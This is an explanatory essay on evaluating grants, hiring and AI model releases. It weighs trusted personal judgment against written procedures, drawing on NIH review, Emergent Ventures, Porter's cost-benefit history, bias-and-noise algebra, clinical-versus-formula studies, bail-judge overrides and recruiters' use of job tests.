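# Personal Trust and Explicit Procedure in High-Stakes Evaluation: Grants, Hiring and AI Model Releases

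## What separates judging by personal trust from judging by explicit procedure?

People who hand out research money, jobs or permissions can seldom check every relevant fact themselves, so they rely on people they trust or on explicit procedures. A funder relies on personal trust when it backs a project because a scientist it respects thinks highly of the applicant. An explicit procedure is a set of criteria and steps written down beforehand, such as a scoring sheet, an examination or an audit. AI companies deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release can go by the judgment of experienced staff who have worked with the model or by a list of tests with thresholds, and in practice they use some of each.

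A trust network is a group of people whose judgments of candidates, projects or systems others accept because of who those people are and who vouches for them. An explicit procedure is an evaluation that follows criteria and steps written down in advance and leaves a record that a third party can check.

### One application, two routes

Suppose a young biologist wants $50,000 to test whether a cheap sensor can detect an infection early. She could apply to Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that the economist Tyler Cowen runs at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, or to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

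Emergent Ventures asks the biologist for 1,500 words. In the Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, Cowen said he runs the rest of the process with paper, pen and several piles of printed applications at home. He reads every proposal, writes to a referee when that seems useful, and decides. In a questionnaire on the American Economic Association's website, he added that previous winners recommend projects to him almost daily, and that he picks referees for technical fields he doesn't know well. People he turns down get no feedback. If the biologist wins, her name may go on a public list like Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures grant recipients, the first cohort* (2018), where Cowen described each project in his own words. If she is rejected, she can't appeal, but she can submit a new proposal at any time.

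At NIH, the applicant's university applies on her behalf, and her application is one of more than 80,000 that year. Over 25,000 outside experts volunteer to read them, according to 27 UNIHTED's *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, a guide by an advocacy group. NIH staff send her proposal to a panel of specialists and screen the panel for conflicts of interest, and any reviewer with a real conflict has to step out. The reviewers write critiques, but the panel discusses only the stronger applications. In 2026 that is 30 to 35% of all applications, down from about half, according to UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, a notice to researchers at the University of California, San Francisco. NIH reduced the share while it works through a backlog from the previous year's lapse in federal funding. If the panel discusses an application, NIH averages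 the scores of all voting reviewers into an "overall impact score", as Cobb (2026) explained in *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*. Whether or not the panel discusses her application, the applicant receives the critiques in what NIH calls the summary statement.

An advisory council then reviews the panel's work, and the director of the relevant institute chooses what to fund. Many institutes used to set a payline, a score cut-off that settled most cases, but NIH has dropped paylines. Its notice of a new funding strategy, effective from January 2026, lists health priorities, scientific opportunity, the research workforce and available money alongside peer review (NIH, 2025). Directors keep their authority over the decision (AACOM, 2025). An NIH deputy director maintains that the change makes peer review more important (NIH, 2026). Dropping paylines also makes the director's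 decision harder to check from outside, because a director who passes over a well-scored application no longer has to explain departing from a cut-off. The White House has proposed going further, with rules that would give political appointees the final say on federal research grants (Vergano, 2026).

The biologist can appeal the review of her application under NIH's *Appeals of Initial Scientific Review*, but she has to allege bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of expertise on the panel, or a factual error that could have substantially changed the outcome. She can't appeal the funding decision, or appeal only because she disagrees with the panel's scientific opinion. If the council sides with her, a panel reviews the original application again, without new material, and that result is final.

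### Where the two routes differ

Personal trust and explicit procedure differ in where a judge's authority comes from and what information the judge may use. Cowen can approve a grant because donors entrusted their money to his judgment in particular. A panel member's score counts because NIH appointed that person under its rules, and another qualified scientist's score would count just as much in the same seat. Cowen may go by the tone of an email or what an earlier winner told him about how the applicant works, whereas a panel member is supposed to judge what is in the application and defend that judgment in writing. The panel therefore leaves critiques of every application and scores for those it discusses, while a single judge doesn't have to leave more than a list of names.

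The two also differ in how people challenge a decision. Someone who loses out under an explicit procedure tries to show that an evaluator didn't follow a step, while someone who loses out in a trust network looks for another patron or a mutual acquaintance who will vouch for them.

These differences are a matter of degree. Discretion, an evaluator's freedom to depart from what a rule or score recommends, blurs them. For example, an NIH director has a good deal of discretion even at the end of a long written process.

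This contrast differs from the one between humans and algorithms. People carry out every step of NIH's procedure, while a calculation may be accepted only out of trust in whoever did it. Early in the twentieth century, officials usually accepted the US Army Corps of Engineers' economic figures on the Corps' authority alone, the historian Theodore Porter writes in *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995).

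Personal judgment does not always favour insiders either. In George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* (2021), Cowen called the programme's grants "something you can win that's not about connections." It had funded more than 200 projects by then, and an early cohort included a teenager in India who was designing brain-computer interfaces. Strangers can win, but the daily recommendations from past winners weaken Cowen's claim slightly, because a winner's friend applies with a reference. Still, NIH panels are also made up of insiders, since their members are specialists in the applicant's own field.

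Secrecy doesn't distinguish the two ways of judging either, since Cowen publishes his winners and NIH panels deliberate in private. A patron could log every recommendation and the project's outcome, which would be a better record than many committees keep.

Audits combine explicit procedure with personal trust. Someone outside the decision checks, against a stated standard, whether claims are true and people followed the required steps. But the firm under audit is usually the auditor's paying client, and Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, observed that it is awkward for outside accountants to announce that a client with a healthy balance sheet is about to go bankrupt. An investor who relies on the audit is therefore also trusting whoever picked the auditor, and this arrangement has sometimes had bad results.

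### What a trusted judge knows

The usual argument for personal judgment starts from tacit knowledge, which is what an evaluator can recognise or do but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

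Scientists judge one another in a similar way. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights the book's account of high-energy physicists, who rely less on refereed publication than on a finely graded sense of which colleagues to believe about what. Porter thinks tacit knowledge works best in tightly knit groups. The resulting weakness is that an outsider can't tell a well-founded hunch from a prejudice.

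Economists draw a related distinction between soft information, which loses meaning when someone else passes it on, and hard information, such as a score, a count or a document, which doesn't. Stein, in *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000), used bank lending as the example. A loan officer who has dealt with the head of a small company for years may come to believe that this person is honest and careful and lend on that basis, but can't prove it in a report to head office. With a mortgage application, anyone in the bank can read the borrower's tax returns. Stein calls information soft if only the person who gathered it can verify it. José Liberti and Mitchell Petersen, in *Information: Hard and Soft* (2019), put more weight on what gets lost in transmission, and they treat the two kinds as ends of a scale.

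Stein built a small model to show when a bank should let its local officers decide. Each of two offices has two possible projects, and there are four units of capital to allocate. Every project has an even chance of being good or bad. A second unit in a good project earns less than the first, but more than a first unit in a bad project.

In a made-up example, two offices each have two projects and two units of money, and each project independently has an even chance of being good. A good project returns 10 on one unit and 16 on two, while a bad project returns 2 on one unit. If nobody knows which projects are good, each gets one unit, and the expected total return is 24. If each officer knows the local projects and can divide the office's two units between them, the expected total rises to 28. A planner who knew every project and could also move money between the offices would raise it to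 29. Knowing the projects therefore adds four times as much as being able to move money between offices, though other figures would change the proportion.

However, officers have to work to learn which projects are good, and the bank's structure affects whether they do. Stein imagines an officer in Little Rock who has studied the local firms carefully, only for head office to move the money to Tulsa. If what the officer learned was soft, the effort is wasted, and an officer who expects this will make less effort. Hard information can reverse the incentive, because officers who gather it can win a larger budget. In Stein's model, officers who can harden information by documenting it spend too much time writing reports and too little getting to know borrowers in ways that are hard to write up. Grant applications that take months to write raise the same problem.

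### Why outsiders ask for numbers

Hard information is also attractive because strangers can inspect it. Legibility is how far an outsider can see how someone reached a decision and contest it. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments remade maps, names and measures so that officials could read a society from a distance, and often destroyed useful local knowledge in doing so. In eighteenth-century Europe, for example, many regions had their own bushel for measuring grain, which worked well among neighbours but poorly for distant trade. Livingstone noted in *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, another review of Porter's book, that people regarded the local bushel as a symbol of liberty and that replacing it took state power.

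In *Trust in Numbers*, Porter argues that evaluators adopt numbers and fixed rules under pressure from powerful outsiders who distrust them, while a profession that is secure enough keeps its discretion. His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which planned harbours and flood defences. The congressmen who oversaw its work wanted projects for their own districts and didn't check its calculations closely. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required that a project's benefits exceed its costs. According to Porter, the law changed little by itself, and the real pressure came from electricity companies and railways that stood to lose business to public dams and canals. They sent people to hearings to ask how the Corps had sampled its data and what interest rates it had assumed.

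Rival agencies did even more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency was to depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. The agencies counted those benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Officials came to see uniform methods as the only way to avoid another such fight. In 1950, a federal committee produced a common manual, known as the Green Book.

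French state engineers had the arithmetic much earlier and never had to standardise it. By 1830 Henri Navier had a rule that a canal should be built if its yearly tonnage, multiplied by the saving per ton over road transport, exceeded its yearly cost. A canal that costs 100,000 francs a year and saves 2 francs a ton would need to carry more than 50,000 tons a year. Yet *The origin of cost–benefit analysis* (Jiang and Marggraf, 2021) found that the French methods never became an official standard for judging projects. The engineers' corps had a legally recognised monopoly, so no rival agency could challenge its figures. Hagendijk, reviewing Porter's book and its reception, reports that the engineers did come under pressure to turn their judgment into rules. Porter attributes their success in resisting to their position as a professional elite inside a centralised state.

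The comparison fits Porter's thesis, with a qualification. Distrust may explain why the Americans settled on one rule for everybody, but the French had their own reasons for calculating costs and benefits. Jiang and Marggraf offer other explanations for the French outcome. French decision-makers cared about factors the calculations left out, such as security and reliability, and the engineers' internal journal encouraged a variety of methods. Two countries are too few to separate these causes.

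Another objection is that Porter makes numbers sound like a replacement for judgment, when good quantitative work requires a great deal of it. Somebody has to decide what a randomised medical trial should measure, which patients to admit and when to stop. Porter has conceded part of this. His 1996 article describes accountants who disguise their judgment as routine computation. *On the virtues and disadvantage of quantification for democratic life*, his reply to Ed Levy's work on medical statistics, grants that randomised trials have a persuasive scientific rationale as well as a political one. This leaves a weaker thesis, that distrust affects how much of their judgment evaluators have to expose or disguise but is little guide to whether their numbers are any good.

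### How each can go wrong

An evaluation is captured when it favours the interests of the people being evaluated, or of a group close to the evaluators. In Marginal Revolution's *The philosophy and practicality of Emergent Ventures* (2018), Cowen argued that the leaders of charitable foundations grow fond of their staff, come to share their outlook, and avoid risky grants that might endanger the institution and its jobs. His remedy was "a single layer of no", meaning one person who decides alone and has no staff to protect. Cowen admitted that this person might use the grants for self-promotion, and advised donors to pick someone they would be happy to see rise in status. Donors then have no protection beyond their choice of person.

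The people who supply the figures for a written procedure can skew its result. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found that the cost estimates used in deciding to build them were systematically too low. They concluded that honest error could not explain the pattern and that lying explained it best.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes a related failure that can happen without anyone lying. Once people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop measuring what they chose it for. After Congress required a comparison of benefits with costs for flood-control projects, and soon for irrigation and navigation projects too, agencies that wanted to build had a reason to count benefits generously. The Bureau of Reclamation's methods included what Jiang and Marggraf call "extravagant measures of indirect benefits".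 The Bureau's engineers may well have believed in those benefits, but the ratio of benefits to costs still became a poorer guide to which dams were worth building.

### High stakes and four yardsticks

The choice between trust and procedure would matter little if evaluators quickly found out when they were wrong. A weather forecaster learns by the next evening whether it rained, and a year of forecasts shows who is good at the job. The choice is difficult in high-stakes evaluations, meaning those where errors have serious consequences, outcomes come late or never, and nobody observes what the rejected options would have done. If a funder backs ten applicants out of a hundred and three of them do something remarkable, that is no evidence about the other ninety. A company that holds back an AI model doesn't learn what harm the model would have caused. With so little feedback on results, people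 judge the evaluator's reputation or method instead.

Where accuracy has been measured, it should count for most in comparing the two approaches. Elsewhere, the comparison has to rely largely on four other criteria. Speed is the time from application to decision. Fast Grants, a COVID-19 research programme that the Mercatus Center advertised in 2020, promised decisions on grants of $10,000 to $500,000 in under 14 days, while an NIH application has to wait for a panel and then a council. Tacit judgment is how much of what a good evaluator notices can affect the result, including impressions that would seem weak if written down. Resistance to capture is how hard it would be for an applicant or the evaluator's friends to skew the outcome. Legibility is how much the rejected biologist learns about the decision and whether she can contest it. NIH provides written criticisms and accepts appeals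 for thirty days after the council meets, while Emergent Ventures sends only a rejection.

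## When does an expert's judgment beat a written rule?

An expert can notice things that a written rule leaves out, but experts also have biases, and their judgment varies from day to day. Whether to give an expert discretion depends on whether the extra information outweighs these errors. Simple algebra shows how to compare the two.

### Soft information against bias and noise

Suppose a funder wants to predict the value of the young biologist's sensor project on a 20-point scale. Her application contains hard information, such as her publications and preliminary data, which supports an estimate of h points. Soft information, such as how she reacts when an experiment fails, would move the estimate up or down by u points. The project's true value is h + u. Across many applicants, u averages zero and has variance s², a measure of how widely it spreads.

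A rule that uses only the application gives h, so its error is u. Assume the harm from an error grows with its square, so missing by four points is four times as bad as missing by two. The rule's average loss is then s².

A judge who has worked with the biologist knows u, but estimates h + u + b + e. Here b is bias, a constant error such as favoring applicants from the judge's own field. The noise, e, varies from one application or one morning to the next, averages zero, and has variance t². The judge's squared error is b² + 2be + e². Because e averages zero, 2be does too, and the average loss is b² + t². The funder should therefore use the judge when b² + t² is less than s².

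If s is 2 points, b is 1.8 and t is 1.5, the rule's loss is 4 and the judge's is 3.24 + 2.25 = 5.49. This judge knows everything relevant about the biologist but still does worse than a rule that leaves out the soft information.

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the noise, because some will score a given application too high and others too low. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average of n judges is t²/n. Four judges with the same tilt have a loss of 3.24 + 2.25/4, or about 3.80, slightly better than the rule. But averaging does not reduce b², so even a hundred such judges would have a loss above 3.24. If b were above 2, no number of them would beat the rule.

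Shared bias is the weak point of a close network, because people who trained in the same laboratories and recommend one another's students probably err in the same direction. If the four judges' biases were just as large but unrelated in direction, their average would lose only about 1.37. Close colleagues also talk before they score, so their noise is correlated. In this example, a correlation of 0.12 between the judges' noise is enough to eliminate the panel's advantage over the rule. Judges who share a bias also tend to agree, and an outsider can easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

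The funder could also start from the rule's estimate and move part of the way towards the judge's. With these numbers, moving about 42% of the way is best and reduces the loss to 2.31. A judge who is less accurate than the rule can still be worth consulting, provided the funder keeps the judge's weight fixed.

| How the funder reaches an estimate | Average loss |
|---|---|
| One judge | 5.49 |
| Rule alone | 4.00 |
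| Average of four judges who share a bias | 3.80 |
| Rule's estimate, moved 42% towards one judge's | 2.31 |
| Average of four judges with unrelated biases | 1.37 |

### Taking advice or handing over the decision

We have assumed so far that the judge reports honestly, but judges who want something different from the funder may slant their advice. Economists have worked out when the funder should let such judges make the decision themselves. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) traces this literature to Bengt Holmström's 1984 work.

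Suppose the right size for a grant is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000. A programme officer knows the right size but always wants to give $10,000 more. Loss is again the squared error, with grants measured in units of $10,000. If the funder ignores the officer and gives everyone $50,000, the average loss is 8.33. If the funder lets the officer decide, the loss is only 1, because every grant is $10,000 too large.

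The funder might instead ask for a recommendation and then decide. But if the funder subtracts $10,000 from every recommendation, the officer will start adding $20,000, and the funder will soon be unable to rely on precise figures. In this example, the officer can credibly tell the funder only whether the right grant is below or above $30,000. The funder then pays $15,000 or $65,000. When the right grant is exactly $30,000, the officer would like to pay $40,000, which is equally far from both amounts, so the officer has no reason to lie about which side of $30,000 a project falls on. The funder's loss is about 3.08, roughly three times the loss from letting the officer decide.

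Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that delegating to a better-informed agent beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If the officer wanted an extra $30,000, delegation would lose 9, and the flat $50,000 grant would be better.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because an agent who expects a veto shapes proposals to get past it, so the proposals reveal less of what the agent knows. A ceiling is less harmful. If the officer may choose any grant up to $90,000, the funder's loss falls to about 0.87, because the ceiling limits the largest grants and leaves the officer free to set the rest.

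The two rules of thumb that recur in this work are to choose the agent whose aims are closest to yours and to give more discretion when you are less certain. Anesi and Seidmann showed that both can fail when there are only a few possible situations and the agent's bias is moderate. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) likewise ask when an imperfectly aligned AI system is good enough to take over a decision.

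### What a rule costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared legal rules, whose content lawmakers decide before anyone acts, with standards, whose content a court decides afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would consider reasonable and the court has to work it out for each case.

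If a funder spends 400 hours building a scoring rubric that saves eight hours on each application, it recovers that time after 50 applications. NIH, which receives more than 80,000 applications a year, would do so on the first day. A small foundation with ten applications a year would need five years, and if it also had to spend 80 hours a year updating the rubric, it would never recover the time.

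By the same arithmetic, if one judge spends ten hours on an application and applying the rubric takes two, a panel of four judges spends forty hours, 38 more than the rubric. By the eleventh application, the rubric has saved more time than it took to develop. The panel's small advantage in accuracy in the earlier example, 3.80 against 4, would have to be worth those 38 hours of experts' time per application.

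A trusted judge is quicker than a written rule for the first decisions of a new kind, but the rule becomes quicker once similar cases keep arriving. A detailed rubric that takes 400 hours to write would occupy one person full time for ten weeks. Fast Grants promised scientists an answer in under 14 days, so it could hardly have started by writing one.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as a rule intends if they can easily find out how it applies to what they are planning. Applicants who can read a funder's rubric will send fewer hopeless proposals, but they will also write to the rubric, which makes its scores a less reliable measure of quality (Goodhart's law).

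### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas for more than seventy years. Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota made the question central to the field with a book published in 1954. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes two ways of turning data about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or similar procedure produces the prediction, and the result is the same whoever applies it.

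Meehl's book reviewed about 20 studies, most of which compared clinical psychologists' predictions with those of simple statistical models. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the models used only part of the clinicians' information but were still more accurate in almost every study. The clinicians' bias and noise therefore reduced their accuracy more than their extra information improved it.

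The much larger body of later evidence is slightly more favourable to clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. The formula did better in 63 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. The ties also strengthen the case for formulas, since a formula that matches an expert is usually far cheaper to apply.

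These results support formulas, but not necessarily explicit procedure in general. An NIH panel follows written steps, but each reviewer scores applications by reading and thinking, so the scoring is clinical by Grove and Meehl's definition.

Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1970 experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg isolated the effect of noise. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's answers from the test's 11 scales, then tested the equation and the clinician on new cases. The equations were almost always more accurate. Each one reproduced a clinician's habits, including the mistaken ones, but applied them the same way every time, so it was more accurate because it removed the noise. The clinicians saw only test scores, though, so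 the experiment can't show how much soft information an expert who knows the patient would add.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who spent his career demonstrating errors of judgment, wrote a joint article with Gary Klein, who studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

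Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. This work led to a training programme for new nurses. The nurses had tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi described, but the interviewers were able to put some of it into writing. A funder who relies on one gifted judge could interview that judge about particular decisions in the same way before the judge retires.

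Stock picking fails the first condition, because buyers would already have responded to any reliable sign that a share would rise by pushing up its price. Long-range political forecasting seems to fail it too, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A prestigious grant could also fulfil its funder's prediction, though to the recipient's benefit. If winners attract jobs and further money because they won, the funder's hunch will look sound whether or not it was.

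Confidence doesn't distinguish a good intuition from a bad one. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and later named this the "illusion of validity".

Skill in one task may not carry over to another, even within one profession. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. In an earlier review that Kahneman and Klein draw on, the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, college admissions officers and people who select personnel. Admissions and personnel selection are very similar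 to awarding grants and jobs.

Kahneman and Klein think algorithms should replace people in approving personal loans. Few borrowers default, so the warning signs are hard for a person to learn, and automated decisions have been fairer, faster and cheaper. Stein's example of a loan officer who lends on an impression of honesty is different, because that officer deals with the same company for years and has many more chances to be proved wrong than one who sees each borrower once.

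### Judges who overrule a risk score

Many institutions now show experts a formula's recommendation and let them overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how much this discretion helped or hurt in 37,855 bail cases, which 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A points system used facts such as age and earlier arrests to recommend releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges could depart from the recommendation for any reason. They did so in 18% of all cases, and in more than half of the cases where the system recommended detention.

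Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offence, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. The economists addressed this by using the court's rota, which in effect assigned similar defendants to strict and lenient judges at random. They estimated how a whole group of defendants would have behaved if released by tracing how misconduct varied between judges who released most of the group and judges who released nearly all of it. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges weren't rated worse merely for releasing more people.

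On average, discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released.

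The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges. A judge's performance in the first half of the cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after the economists allowed for statistical noise. They also ran a test similar to Goldberg's, using a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the more skilled judges did better than theirs, which suggests they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

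In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources when they set bail, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to news that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, and detained more people whom the algorithm rated low-risk.

The court would have had trouble finding its best judges in order to trust them, as this result seems to recommend. Years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor didn't predict skill. The only background that did was police work, and former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to rate any particular judge reliably. A patron who makes twenty grants a year would need thirty years to make 600.

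However, the bail study tests judgment based on little knowledge of the person being judged. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. An NIH reviewer who knows an applicant's laboratory has far more private information than those judges had. The study is good evidence against letting people overrule a score after a brief look at the file, but weak evidence about evaluators who have known a candidate for years.

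Findings from other professions are mostly similar. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which frequent overrides by hiring managers were associated with worse hires. They also cite a study in which most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they cite another finding that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. This may be because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, though the finding alone can't show that they are right.

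### Goals that nobody measures

A defender of discretion can object that these studies measure only recorded outcomes. A judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing another goal, such as keeping a parent with young children out of jail. A grantmaker whose projects produce few papers may have been trying to start a new field.

Angelova and colleagues make a good case that different goals don't excuse the bail judges who did worse than an algorithm. The law in the city they studied allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so judges had no authority to pursue other goals. Some judges might have cared more about certain kinds of misconduct, but the results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society,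 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness either, since judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

That reply doesn't transfer easily to grants or hiring. Angelova and colleagues point out that judges passing sentence and colleges choosing students may legitimately pursue several aims, and that an algorithm often covers only some of them. A research funder is in the same position. But nobody has shown that experts do better on the unmeasured goals. A funder who believes they do could ask them to name those goals in advance and score each one separately, so that the claim could at least be checked later.

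### Rare decisions with slow feedback

Grants and AI releases fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions poorly. It may take ten years to learn whether the biologist's sensor is useful. A company releases a limited number of AI models, and each differs from the one before. Evaluators in these fields can have decades of experience without the kind of practice that made the nurses reliable.

A rule also needs feedback. Kahneman and Klein say that building a trustworthy algorithm requires the right list of variables, an outcome you can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that the algorithm won't become obsolete. The formulas in the 136 studies did well at predicting outcomes that researchers could check. Nobody has checked a new rubric for ambitious research in this way, and its weights may be wrong. In the algebra, a rule with a bias of r has a loss of s² + r².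 If r is 1.3 points, the rule's loss rises from 4 to 5.69, which is higher than the single judge's 5.49, so the judge is the better choice.

A funder can measure some of these quantities without waiting for results. If two judges with the same bias score the same applications without talking to each other, half the average squared difference between their scores estimates t². But any bias they share cancels out when the funder subtracts one score from the other, so two friends from the same network can agree closely and both be wrong. Adding judges from a different network would show whether the two groups' biases differ, but not which group is right.

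Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem, an exercise that Klein devised for teams about to commit to a plan. Everyone imagines that the plan has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. Then each person reads out a reason, starting with the leader. This gives people a chance to voice doubts they have kept to themselves, which may be especially useful among colleagues who like and trust one another.

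It can also help to ask an expert about only part of a decision. An engineer who builds sensors finds out within weeks whether a design works, so her opinion on whether the biologist's device will work deserves a lot of weight. She has had no such practice at predicting whether hospitals will be using it in ten years.

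## Do tests and examinations choose better people than managers and patrons?

Employers find out sooner than most evaluators whether they chose well, so hiring offers some of the best evidence on personal trust and explicit procedure. In routine jobs, recruiters who follow test results closely tend to hire people who stay longer, and interviews with fixed questions predict performance better than unstructured ones. The record in government is mixed. Patronage was associated with lower tax revenue in Britain's colonies but with better captains in the Royal Navy. Examinations for American customs staff attracted better-qualified people but did not clearly make the customs offices more efficient.

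### Recruiters who overrule a job test

The bail judges who overruled a risk score usually had a written report and a few minutes of video. Recruiters can interview applicants, so they have a better chance than the judges of learning something a score misses. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how recruiters used that chance at 15 firms that had bought the same job test. The firms were hiring for low-skilled service work similar to data entry, marking standardised exams or answering phones in a call centre.

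Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. The testing company had matched earlier applicants' answers with how they later performed, and its algorithm rated each new applicant green, yellow or red. About 48% were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the colour and their firms encouraged them to consider it, but they could hire whomever they preferred.

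The economists judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of these workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so turnover was expensive. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the economists could compare locations with and without it. New hires stayed just over 25% longer when the firms used the test.

To measure discretion, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions. A recruiter makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each colour. The yellow was chosen over two unhired greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have produced six, the maximum possible, so the recruiter's exception rate is two sixths, or 33%. Dividing by the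 maximum keeps a recruiter from looking wilful merely because few greens applied. The average rate was 22%.

Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points), the people they hired stayed about 6% less time. This was true even among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants. The test also lengthened stays less where recruiters often ignored it. It lengthened them by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above the average.

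A recruiter who learns a lot from interviews should overrule the test often, so a high exception rate can reflect good judgment. If recruiters made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, those who made the most should have had the best hires. Their hires were worse, so Hoffman and colleagues concluded that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. Some exceptions may still have been wise, but the bad ones outweighed them.

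The records didn't show job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow after every green had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held when the economists looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. They also compared the people hired as exceptions with applicants whom the same recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellows, though the second estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

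Among the roughly one quarter of hires whose output per hour was recorded, recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. They therefore do not seem to have accepted less loyal workers in order to get faster ones.

Nobody randomly assigned recruiters more or less discretion, so the study was not an experiment. The jobs were also unusually well suited to a test. Everyone did much the same task alone, thousands of earlier workers had shown which answers predicted success, and the recruiters rarely supervised the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues expect private impressions to be more useful in skilled and complex jobs. They warn that even in routine jobs, removing discretion could demoralise managers and would prevent the few who do know better from using their judgement. A firm could instead cap the number of exceptions, much as a funder might limit the grants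 an officer may choose.

### What an interview can predict

Most employers interview people whether or not they use a test. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same planned questions, and the interviewer scores the answers against a set scale. The interviewer still uses personal judgment, but follows an explicit procedure for what to ask and how the answers count.

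Psychologists measure how well a selection method works by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues report an average validity of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, based on their 2022 reanalysis of earlier research.

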